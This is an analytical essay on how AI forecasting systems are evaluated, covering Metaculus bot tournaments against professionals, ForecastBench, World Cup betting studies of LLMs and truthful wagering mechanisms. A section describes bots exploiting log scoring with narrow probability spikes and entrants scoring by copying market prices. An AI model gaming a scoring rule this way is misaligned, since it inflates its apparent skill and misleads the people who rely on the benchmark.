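| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, high reasoning | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, reasoning | 7.2 | 3.8 to 10.6 |
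| Grok 4.1 Fast, high reasoning | 6.9 | 2.8 to 11.0 |

If someone reran the tournament many times with fresh questions, about 95% of intervals like these would contain the bot's true average. GPT-5.1 leads Claude by 2.4 points, but if the two averages are treated as independent, the margin of error on that gap is the square root of 4.1² + 2.6², or about 4.9 points, so the true order could easily be the reverse. The averages aren't quite independent, because the bots answered the same questions. A better test would take the difference on each question and put an interval around the average difference. Metaculus also warns that the shared prompt may suit some models more than others. Since the house bots didn't change after January, the table doesn't cover models released later.

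The clearer result is that more reasoning helps. Metaculus ran eight models in a standard version and a version with more reasoning, and the version with more reasoning scored higher for all eight. If the extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, though the evidence is somewhat weaker than this because all eight pairs faced the same questions. The difference was large for GPT-5.1, which scored 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 in the standard version.

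The choice of search service hardly seemed to matter. Eleven house bots combined DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups. The best two averaged 3.5 and 3.2, with intervals extending several points on either side.

On the open leaderboard, the winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points per question, and the bot in tenth place averaged 13.9. The same rough calculation gives this 5.0-point gap a margin of error of 6.0 points, so the results don't establish that the first bot is better than the tenth, let alone better than the second. When Metaculus ranked the bots without the questions that the professionals also answered, two of the top ten changed, which also suggests noise. A single question can also change a total substantially. Even with Metaculus's limits on extreme forecasts, the worst possible miss on a yes-or-no question lowers a bot's total by 100 × ln(0.999/0.001) = 691 points, about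 an eighth of the winner's total.

The best house bot came 18th. A house bot had won in early 2025 and another had come second in the following quarter, so bots with a simple prompt have lost ground. Metaculus attributes this to better scaffolding, the software that controls what a model searches for, which steps it takes and how its answers are combined. That is plausible, but outside developers also had access to newer models. Of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey, nine reported using GPT-5.4, which none of the leading house bots used. Using GPT-5.4 also had the strongest correlation with a high score in the survey, although none of the 33 correlations Metaculus tested remained significant after it corrected for the number of tests.

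### The bots against the professionals

To compare bots with people, Metaculus combined the forecasts of a team of ten bots, taking the median on yes-or-no questions, and did the same for the ten professionals. It chose the bots by their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer. The top ten of more than a hundred bots owe their rank partly to luck, and choosing them on separate questions should keep that luck from inflating the team's score in the comparison.

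The match had 99 questions. The bot team's average head-to-head score was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The score is a logarithm of a ratio, so a deficit of 1.25 points corresponds to the bots giving the actual outcome 79% where the professionals gave it 80%. The ends of the interval correspond to about 76% and 82%.

The professionals won, but if the two teams were equally good, the professionals would still finish at least this far ahead about a quarter of the time. Metaculus rightly cautions against calling the result a tie. The interval is compatible with a small advantage for either side and makes a large one unlikely.

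Confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take roughly 800 questions. With 99 questions, the interval extends 3.62 points on each side of the average. To exclude zero, it would have to be about 2.9 times narrower, so that it extends less than 1.25 points on each side. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so the match would need 2.9², or about 8.4, times as many questions.

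Even with 800 questions, if the true gap were exactly 1.25, about half of all matches would show a smaller gap and fail to establish a difference. An 80% chance of success would take about 1,700 questions. With 99 questions per season and three seasons a year, 800 questions would take almost three years and 1,700 almost six, and by then the bots would be running on entirely different models. For most purposes it is more useful to ask whether the gap is small enough not to matter. If the organiser had said in advance that any gap under 5 points was negligible, the spring interval would have fallen just within that limit.

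The change since 2025 is much easier to establish than the remaining gap:

| Season | Bot team against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots gained 18.8 points between the last two rows, with a margin of error of about 9. The standard deviation of scores on individual questions also fell from about 42 points to about 18 (calculated from the intervals), so the two teams now rarely disagree by much. Before that, there was no visible trend in the bots' favour, even though the models were improving.

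The result was similar the next season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the bot team and a p-value of 0.935, which implies an interval of roughly −6.6 to 6.1. Pooling the two seasons gives a score of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1.

Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. These rankings probably overstate the professionals' skill relative to the bots, because each professional could read the other nine's forecasts and comments before settling on a number, whereas each bot worked alone. The team comparison reduces this advantage by pooling the bots' forecasts too. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because weaker bots influenced the median. In the summer,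 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

### Spikes, rejected forecasts and overlapping questions

On a question that asks for a number, a forecaster submits a curve that spreads probability over the possible values, and the log score depends on the curve's height at the true value. Some bots exploited this by putting narrow spikes at the possible answers, which can raise the score even when the forecaster knows nothing more about the answer. Suppose the answer must be a whole number between 0 and 20 and a forecaster considers ten of the values equally likely. A smooth curve over those values has a height of 0.1. If the forecaster instead puts each value's 10% into a spike a tenth of a unit wide, the height at each of those values is 1. The log score rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, as much as if the forecaster had raised a correct yes-or-no forecast from 10% to 100%.

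In a sense, the spiked curve represents a forecaster's beliefs more accurately, since a manufacturer can't deliver 63.4 aircraft. But bots submit their curves through software, while people have to draw theirs on a screen, where such spikes are impractical. Only some of the bots had thought of the trick, too. Metaculus converted the affected questions it found to a format in which forecasters give each whole number its own probability, so spikes no longer give an advantage.

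This flaw matters for the match against the professionals because the bot team came close to parity only with the help of numeric questions, the type that was easiest to game. The team scored +3.5 on numeric questions, −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on multiple-choice questions. Without the numeric questions, it would have been almost 3 points behind instead of 1.25. The numeric advantage may not have come from spikes, since Metaculus had removed those it discovered and there were only 27 numeric questions.

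A second problem is that the worst forecasts go unpenalized. Metaculus's software rejects a numeric forecast that puts almost no probability inside the question's permitted range, because the penalty would be enormous. If the bot doesn't send a replacement, it has missed the question and scores 0, the same as an average forecast. The website also stops people from making such forecasts, so this probably didn't bias the match much. It matters more for comparing the house bots, because the weaker models made most of these errors and so look better than they are.

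Some questions depended on the same event, so a bot that happened to be right about it would collect points several times over. Metaculus gave some of these questions a lower weight. Without the weights, the same ten bots would have finished in the top ten, with eighth and tenth place swapped.

Overlap also makes intervals too narrow. If 99 questions came in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.3 between the scores within each group, they would carry only as much information as about 62 independent questions (99/(1 + 2 × 0.3)). All the questions in the match against the professionals had full weight. Metaculus drew them at random from each week's list, which makes heavy overlap less likely but doesn't rule it out.

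### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and bots compete on one leaderboard. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. Hundreds of entrants had forecast, among other things, the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers.

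The Cup scores a forecast's accuracy for as long as the forecast stands, so an entrant gains by answering early and updating whenever there is news. A bot can check every question every hour for four months, which few people with jobs can do. A bot's win therefore reflects both accuracy and frequent updating, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed. This may not matter to someone who wants forecasts that stay current, but the match against the professionals is a better test of whether models have better judgement than people given the same information.

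The human field was also weaker. The Cup is open to anyone, and the world's best forecasters may not enter. A single season's placings depend a lot on luck. A system from the startup Preseen came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer. Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with Preseen, describes such placings as "more like exhibition results" than stringent tests.

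The winning bot was also leading one of Metaculus's bot-only contests at the time of the report, which is some further evidence in its favour. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, yet he finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Either expensive scaffolding adds little, or the contest is too short to show its benefit.

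### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large 14% of the time. That is weak evidence of either a difference or equality, because a test with too few questions gives high p-values whether or not there is a gap.

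ForecastBench has far more questions than the Metaculus match, but its superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the benchmark compares them with today's systems using the chain of overlapping questions described above. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures AI systems that keep improving against human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says the extrapolation gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

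Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants on the tournament leaderboard can score well by copying the market price they receive with each question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's 527 entries as of August with those prices. Among the entries with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in July, but both did roughly as well as an entrant who copied the price would have. Even beating the price would not clearly show forecasting skill, because the price is typically ten days old by the deadline and an entrant could look up a newer one.

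The questions generated from data are better evidence that models can forecast without a crowd to copy. They mostly require looking up a data series and calculating how often it moves by a given amount, which suits a model. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard for these questions.

By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* was describing AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best people on traditional questions. The Metaculus matches support "equal", to within a few points, but not "better", since the professionals finished narrowly ahead in both seasons. The same article reports that researchers still thought AI systems worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won an election. The Cup's four-month season also doesn't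 test forecasts over several years, where a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, quoted in the Hindustan Times, thinks human judgement still has an edge.

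## Betting against the market price: four models at the 2026 World Cup

Letting forecasters bet at the market price is the most direct test of whether their forecasts contain information that the price doesn't already reflect. A peer score can't show this, because it compares forecasters with each other. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports this test for four models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 (in ChatGPT), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok.

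About a day before each of the 104 matches, each model got the same prompt in its ordinary consumer app and searched the web. It then gave probabilities for a win by the first team, a draw and a win by the second team. It could also stake up to $100 of virtual money on one of the three results. Before Brazil played Norway, for example, one model gave 55%, 25% and 20% and staked $40 on Brazil. Norway won 2–1, so the model lost the $40.

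### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the amount a bettor gets back for each dollar staked if the bet wins. One divided by the odds is therefore roughly the probability of the result, but the three figures for a match add up to more than 1. The excess is the bookmaker's margin, which averaged 5% in this data.

For Brazil against Japan, Ding and colleagues calculated probabilities of 55%, 25% and 20%. With the average margin, the odds would be about 1.73, 3.81 and 4.76. The inverses of these odds are 0.5775, 0.2625 and 0.21, which sum to 1.05. Dividing each inverse by 1.05 gives the original probabilities.

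If a result has probability p and the odds are d, a one-dollar bet returns p × d on average. Someone who agrees with the bookmaker therefore expects to get back about 95 cents per dollar from any of the three bets. A bettor has to put Brazil's chance above 57.75%, not just above 55%, to expect a profit on it.

Dividing by the total assumes that the margin is the same on every result. Hegarty and Whelan (2024), in *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets*, note that odds translate directly into probabilities if all bets on an event have the same expected return. But bets on outsiders often have a worse expected return than bets on favourites, and the division then makes favourites look slightly less likely than they are. The problem is smaller on exchanges. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), another study of the same World Cup, used prices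 from Polymarket, where the margin was only about 1%.

Bookmakers settle these bets on the score after 90 minutes plus stoppage time. If a knockout match is level at that point, a bet on the draw wins and a bet on either team loses, even if that team goes through in extra time or on penalties.

Ding and colleagues seem to have applied this rule inconsistently. *WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a study of six models at the same tournament, counts seven knockout matches that were level after 90 minutes. A forecaster who always backed the favourite would have missed all seven, plus the three normal-time upsets that Ding and colleagues name. That makes ten misses, but they report only nine for each model and for the market. They probably recorded at least one extra-time win as an ordinary win. If the favourite won that match, a $100 bet on it at odds of 1.73 would count as won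 instead of lost, a difference of $173.

### Two scoreboards

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Bets | Staked | Profit | Return | Bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 5% |
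| Market | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – | – | – | – | – |

The Brier score here adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for all three results, so a forecast of one third for each scores 0.667. Log loss is the log score with the sign reversed, and lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss.

The market has the best Brier score, and Ding and colleagues emphasize that no model beat it, but its lead over Claude is only 0.0017. If a model typically differs from the market by shifting three percentage points from one team to the other, luck alone can move the average difference in Brier score over 104 matches by about 0.01 in either direction. On log loss, Grok and Claude are slightly ahead of the market. Three of the models also have better Brier scores than the market in the knockout stage, although the paper's text says the market led there too. Gemini has the worst Brier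 score overall, but it was narrowly ahead of the market in the group stage, and its whole deficit comes from the 32 knockout matches. The safest conclusion is that the tournament was too short to show a difference in skill between any of the five.

A longer tournament might not have helped much. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate the possible Brier score advantage over an actively traded, well-calibrated market at only about 0.01 to 0.03. Confirming a lead at the low end of that range takes far more questions than a World Cup has matches.

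The scores are close because the forecasts were similar. The correlation between each model's probability for the first team and the market's was between 0.97 and 0.99. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast and ChatGPT in 92%, so they may have started from the market price and adjusted it slightly. Gemini mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts, but its probabilities were still close to the market's. Either the articles it read reflected the odds, or the football information alone led to similar numbers.

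### The same favourite, opposite bets

All four models named the same result as most likely in 92% of matches. Their returns could still differ because the most likely result isn't necessarily the best bet.

Two invented forecasts show how models that favour the same team can place different bets at the Brazil–Japan odds used earlier. One model gives Brazil 60%, the draw 22% and Japan 18%. Another gives 52%, 26% and 22%. By the first forecast, a dollar on Brazil returns $1.04 on average, so the first model should back Brazil. By the second, a dollar returns an average of 90 cents on Brazil and $1.05 on Japan, so the second model should back Japan, even though it forecasts that Japan will probably lose.

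Claude backed a draw or an outsider in 58% of its bets, and it tended to stake more when it was less confident. Grok, by contrast, backed the favourite in 95% of its bets. Ding and colleagues describe Claude as seeing the price and overriding it. That is a little unfair, because a bettor is supposed to make money by looking for results that the price undervalues. But this works only if the model's disagreements with the price contain information, and there is little sign here that Claude's did.

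The average stake was $84 for Gemini, $61 for Grok, $27 for ChatGPT and $21 for Claude. The $100 limit applied to each match separately, so staking either the full $100 or nothing would maximize expected profit. Smaller stakes make sense for a bettor who wants steadier results. Ding and colleagues nevertheless regard Gemini's near-maximum bets as poor discipline.

The paper says that betting against the market was unprofitable for every model, but its table shows that Grok made 33% on its five bets against the favourite. Five bets are too few to support a conclusion, and the losses are also weak evidence. Claude lost 24% on about 42 such bets. At odds of around 4, luck can move the return on 42 equal bets by about 50 percentage points either way, so Claude's result is consistent with the 5% loss that the margin alone would cause.

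Ding and colleagues also write that models did worse the more they bet against the market. That is true of the dollars won, but per dollar staked, ChatGPT did better than Gemini despite betting against the favourite far more often.

### A flat $100 on every favourite

As a baseline, Ding and colleagues calculated that a bettor who put $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any model did.

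One reason is that this bettor staked the most, $10,400. Its return was 10.0%, slightly below Grok's 10.3%. Grok also bet on every match and nearly always backed the favourite, which suggests that Grok's choice of stakes and its few bets against the favourite added almost nothing to its return per dollar staked.

The other reason is that favourites did unusually well. Those priced at around a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time. If the prices had been right, the flat bettor would have lost about $500 to the margin, a return of −5% instead of +10%. Luck could explain that difference, since it can shift the return on 104 such bets by about 15 percentage points either way. One tournament is too little data to tell whether favourites were lucky or the odds underrated them, so the result doesn't show that backing favourites is a good strategy.

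The ranking also depends on what the profit is divided by. Claude lost 18.1% of the money it staked but 2.6% of the $10,400 it could have staked, because it staked little. By the second measure, Grok made 6.3%, Gemini 3.1% and ChatGPT 1.1%, so Gemini and ChatGPT swap places.

### Six models, one pick each

Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with the Chinese models Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Seed 2.0 Pro. Before every match, each model got the same file on both teams, searched the web and made seven picks, such as the result, the exact score and whether there would be more than 2.5 goals. With a few questions about the tournament as a whole, this came to 4,494 predictions. The models gave no probabilities and staked no money. They earned a fixed number of points for each correct pick. (Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*, instead had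 ten models fill in the whole bracket in advance, which raises problems of partial credit that a later section covers.)

The models got the result right in 63.9% of matches on average, while always picking the bookmaker's favourite would have been right in 64.4%. They picked the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches. A majority vote of the six models got 68 matches right, one more than always picking the favourite and one fewer than Claude. The models agreed on 76% of results, so voting couldn't add much.

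The result is easy to predict when one team is much stronger. The handicap is a better test of whether the models can outpredict the bookmaker, because it gives the weaker team a head start chosen to make both sides about equally likely to win the bet. The models picked the correct side of the handicap between 52.9% and 58.7% of the time. With 104 matches, the margin of error is nearly 10 points, so even the best model's record could be due to chance.

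Wang and colleagues criticise the models for being too reluctant to predict draws, since they picked between 8 and 14 draws and there were 27. The low counts are mostly due to asking for a single pick per match. A draw is rarely the most likely result, so a good forecaster seldom picks it. In the study by Ding and colleagues, where the models could give probabilities, they gave draws an average chance of about 23%, which implies about 24 draws in 104 matches.

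Claude came first on points here, but in the other study it had the best Brier score of the four models and lost the most money. Its lead on points is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues drew new sets of 104 matches at random from the real ones, Claude finished first in 54% of them. When they added up the same predictions in five different ways, three models each won at least once.

### A whole season with one bankroll

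In both World Cup studies, a model's losses on one day did not limit its bets the next day. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) made losses carry over by giving each model a single bankroll, scaled to £100,000, for a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models had no internet access. They used past results and player data to write their own statistical software, then bet at bookmakers' odds with a margin of about 5.3%. Five models each played the season five times.

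| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 |

Every model lost money on average, and 22 of the 25 runs ended in a loss. The last column compares each model's forecasts with the market's on the bets it placed. The models that forecast worse also lost more, so profit and score broadly agree over five seasons' worth of bets, but they may disagree in a single season. For example, Gemini's best run made almost as much as GPT-5.4's best, although Gemini's forecasts were far worse.

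Some of the losses had little to do with forecasting. Kimi wrote a correct function for choosing stakes but never managed to call it, and in one run it accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. In 13 of the 25 runs, the model at some point failed to use the betting tools correctly.

Because the season was in the past, the models could also have remembered results. GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, then bet according to its statistical model, as instructed. Grady and colleagues argue that memory can't have helped much, because the models did so badly.

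### When profit equals the log score

Grady and colleagues also give a formula that connects betting to scoring. It assumes that there is no margin and that the bettor divides the whole bankroll among the possible results in proportion to their forecast probabilities. If the bettor gave the actual result probability p and the market's odds implied q, the bankroll is multiplied by p/q. Its logarithm grows by ln p − ln q, which is the bettor's log score minus the market's.

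This makes it possible to recalculate the World Cup returns from the log losses, as if all four models had used this rule. With no margin, Grok's bankroll would have grown by about half over the 104 matches and Claude's by about a tenth. ChatGPT's would have halved, and Gemini's would have fallen by about three quarters. Claude would have moved from last place to second with the same probabilities. These figures are rough because the published log losses have only three decimals.

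With a 5% margin, the rule would be ruinous. Paying the margin on the whole bankroll 104 times would leave even Grok with less than 1% of its money. Actual bettors stake only part of the bankroll, and only when they expect a profit. The Kelly criterion, the rule that maximises long-run growth, gives the fraction to stake on a single result as

(p × d − 1) / (d − 1).

In the Brazil–Japan example, the model that gives Brazil a 60% chance of winning should stake 5.3% of its bankroll on Brazil, and the one that gives Japan a 22% chance should stake 1.3% on Japan. A model that gives Brazil a 55% chance should bet nothing, even though it thinks Brazil is more likely than not to win.

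Grok mostly bet more on heavier favourites. The correlation of its stakes with its confidence was 0.85, but their correlation with the gap between its forecast and the market price was only 0.13. Ding and colleagues call this staking "Kelly-like" because Grok bet more when it was more confident, but the Kelly stake depends on the gap between forecast and price.

### What profit adds to a score, and what it costs

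A simple case shows what profit measures. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if an event happens and costs q, and a model with forecast p buys p − q contracts, or sells them if the number is negative. Write o for the outcome, 1 or 0. The profit is

(p − q)(o − q) = ½ [(q − o)² − (p − o)² + (p − q)²].

The first two terms in the brackets are the market's Brier score minus the model's. The third is the squared difference between the model's probability and the price, which is never negative. So a model can make money with a worse Brier score than the market if its probability differs enough from the price in the right direction.

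Yang and colleagues give an example in which the true probability is 60% and the price is 50 cents. A forecaster who says 45% has an expected Brier score of 0.26, which is better than the 0.33 of one who says 90%. But the forecaster who says 45% sells and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while the one who says 90% buys and gains 10 cents. With a fixed stake, the exaggeration doesn't reduce the profit, because the forecast only determines whether to buy or sell.

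Profit also depends on how accurate the market price is. In *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, Li (2025) imagines one model that is better at sports and another that is slightly better at finance. The first has the better overall Brier score, but the second makes more money if sports prices are already accurate and finance prices aren't.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) splits the returns of newer models into their score advantage over the market and a second term. Claude Fable 5 had a slightly larger score advantage than one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro (12.3 against 11.7 on the paper's scale). Its return was smaller (29.0 against 38.9) because Gemini's second term was much larger. The intervals for both score advantages exclude zero, so the failure to beat the market at the World Cup may not hold for every market or for newer models.

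The formula also shows that betting needn't be noisier than scoring. The squared disagreement is known before the event, so under that staking rule all the luck in the profit comes from the Brier scores. Most contests use rules that add noise. Under Yang and colleagues' one-dollar rule, a forecast that moves from just below the price to just above it switches the whole stake to the other side, while the Brier score barely changes. When models choose their own stakes, a few large bets can determine the total. In the World Cup study, even with equal stakes, luck could have moved Claude's return by about 30 percentage points either way, so finishing 28 points behind Grok doesn't show that Claude was the worse bettor.

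None of the 23 models that Yang and colleagues tested broke even. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest return, 98 cents per dollar. Even with 1,367 events, its margin of error was 9 cents, and that range includes the averages of 11 other models. DeepSeek-R1 had a Brier score of 0.303, worse than answering 50% every time. It still got back 88 cents per dollar, more than Grok-4, which had one of the best Brier scores.

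Yang and colleagues try to correct for this with the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average gain by its volatility. Claude Opus 4.1 falls from first to fourteenth by this measure. But every model's average gain was negative, and dividing a loss by a larger volatility brings it closer to zero, so for a given average loss, a model with more erratic results gets a better score.

Profit reflects more than forecasting accuracy, and some of what it adds is worth testing. *Prediction Arena* (2026), in which models trade real money, uses a fixed set of markets on Kalshi to test forecasting and lets models search freely on Polymarket to test whether they can find mispriced markets. An organiser who wants to know which model forecasts best can avoid most of the noise by collecting only probabilities and applying the same staking rule to all of them. Letting the models choose their own stakes makes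 sense for finding out which one to trust with money, but that takes many more bets than a World Cup provides.

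## Bets between two models with different probabilities

When no market covers a question, two models can bet against each other if they have a rule for setting the price and size of the bet. The most obvious rule rewards models for misstating their forecasts.

Suppose model A gives an event a 70% probability and model B gives it 40%. A buys a contract from B that pays a dollar if the event happens. At a price of 55 cents, halfway between the forecasts, each model has an expected gain of 15 cents under its own forecast. They can't both gain on average, because one model's gain is the other's loss. If the true probability is 60%, A gains 5 cents per contract on average and B loses 5.

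### A bet that rewards honest forecasts

Suppose A assigns an event a probability of 70% and B assigns it 40%, and whichever model reports the higher probability buys one contract from the other at the midpoint price. If A expects B to report 40%, A does best to report 41%, which lowers the price from 55 cents to 40.5 cents and raises A's expected gain from 15 cents to 29.5 cents. By the same reasoning, B does best to report 69% if it expects A to report 70%. If both do this, B buys a contract it values at 40 cents for 55 cents, and A sells a contract it values at 70 cents for the same price. Each then has an expected loss of 15 cents, and anyone reading the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that B assigns the event the higher probability.

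The solution is to make the bet smaller when the stated forecasts are closer together. If A moves its report slightly towards B's, the price falls by half that amount, and A saves this on every contract it still buys. But A also buys fewer contracts, and loses an expected gain of half the gap between the forecasts on each one it gives up. The saving and the loss cancel at the honest report only if the number of contracts is proportional to the gap. The blog post *Even Odds* derives the rule in a similar way, with the added condition that both sides expect the same profit.

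In the simplest version, the number of contracts equals the gap. Write a and b for the two reports and y for the outcome, 1 or 0. A receives

(a − b)(y − (a + b)/2) = ½ [(y − b)² − (y − a)²].

The right-hand side is half of B's Brier score minus half of A's. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, and A's report affects only A's own score, so A does best in expectation by reporting honestly, whatever B reports. In the example, A buys 0.3 of a contract at 55 cents. A gains 13.5 cents if the event happens and loses 16.5 cents if it doesn't, and each side expects to gain 4.5 cents by its own forecast.

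This table shows what A can expect from different reports when its real forecast is 70% and B says 40%:

| A's report | Price | Expected gain, one contract | Expected gain, size equal to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 40.5 cents | 29.5 cents | 0.3 cents |
| 55% | 47.5 cents | 22.5 cents | 3.4 cents |
| 70% | 55 cents | 15 cents | 4.5 cents |
| 90% | 65 cents | 5 cents | 2.5 cents |

When a model bets against a fixed market price, its profit also includes half the squared gap between its forecast and the price. Betting at the midpoint of the two models' forecasts removes this extra amount. If A forecasts 70% and B forecasts 40%, A buys 0.3 of a contract at 55 cents instead of 40. This costs A an extra 4.5 cents ($0.045), which is half the squared gap. So over any number of bets, the model with the better total Brier score makes a profit. The profit is as noisy as the score, so it takes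 just as many questions to tell whether a lead is due to luck.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) analyses a bet of this kind between two friends. If neither friend's estimates are too high or too low on average, the one whose estimates vary less around the true probability gains on average, even if the two tend to make the same mistakes. With the bet above, if A is typically off by 10 points and B by 20, A gains ½(0.2² − 0.1²), or 1.5 cents per question. Aldous and Bruss call this "a gentleman's bet" and remark in a footnote that someone who isn't a gentleman might consider misstating their probability. Misstating it isn't profitable if the rule sets both the price and the size from the stated forecasts, but it is if A can state a low number to get a low price and then decide how much to buy.

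The rule produces small bets, which is a practical problem for people who use it with real money. If A and B are each willing to risk $25, A puts in $8.25, B puts in $6.75, and the winner takes the $15. One person who introduced the rule to a group of bettors reported in the comments on *Even Odds* that two prominent members gave it up because their bets were so small. Scaling the stakes up until one side reaches its limit makes lying profitable again, according to *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*. In our example, A's expected gain after scaling is about $6.80 if it is honest and $12.40 if it reports 41%. The two sides should therefore fix the maximum first and accept the stakes the formula gives.

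Another commenter noticed that the leftover money can also distort the reports. If A and B know they will bet again with it, the first report can influence the terms of the second bet. An organiser can prevent this by allowing only one bet per question.

### More than two players

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extend the bet to any number of players with unequal stakes. A wagering mechanism is a rule that turns several forecasts and stakes into payments once the outcome is known. In theirs, called weighted-score wagering, a player who stakes m and scores s receives a net payment of

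m × (s − the average score of all players, weighted by their stakes).

The score here can be 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. If two players each stake a dollar, the payment is half the difference between their scores, which is the same bet as before. Kilgour and Gerchak proposed a version with equal stakes in 2004, according to *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012).

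Suppose model C joins with a forecast of 55% and each model stakes $100.

| | Event happens | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A (70%) | +$12.75 | −$17.25 |
| B (40%) | −$14.25 | +$15.75 |
| C (55%) | +$1.50 | +$1.50 |

Lambert and colleagues prove that the mechanism is truthful, meaning that each player's expected payment is highest when it reports its real forecast, whatever the others report. The mechanism is also budget-balanced. The payments add up to zero, so it needs no sponsor. Nobody can lose more than their stake. A player who splits a stake among several accounts with the same forecast receives the same total, which is useful when a developer can open accounts for free. Lambert and colleagues also show that, given a few more conditions, essentially no other mechanism has all these properties. (In a later paper, *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, they derive the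 Brier version from a modified form of racetrack betting, in which the winners share the pot.)

But the last row of the table shows a weakness. C makes $1.50 whatever happens, because its forecast is the average of the other two. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, by Chen, Devanur and colleagues, shows that a player can make a sure profit whenever the other players disagree. Here, C could do so by reporting anything from about 53% to 57%. This can't happen with only two players, because each has a single opponent.

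Chen and colleagues point out that players can't see the other forecasts in advance, so they don't know which report gives the sure profit. I think this protects a contest between models less than one between people, because a developer who knows which models have entered can often run them on the same question and estimate their average.

Chen and colleagues instead compare each player with the others' average forecast, not their average score. C then receives nothing, and the organiser keeps $2.25 in this example. Oddly, this method can raise a player's expected profit when a rival switches to the same forecast. Suppose three players with equal stakes report 10%, 40% and 70%. The middle player matches the others' average and gets nothing. If the first player switches to 40%, the middle player now expects a profit.

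Under this mechanism, honest reporting is also the best strategy only for players who act alone. If A and B secretly agree to report 55%, all three forecasts are the same and nobody pays anything. With honest reports, A and B would have lost $1.50 in total, so the agreement leaves them better off, and the organiser learns neither of their real forecasts. Lambert and colleagues claim that honesty is best for groups as well, but this seems to hold only for groups whose members share one belief. This matters when an organiser lets one developer enter several models, because the developer could coordinate their reports.

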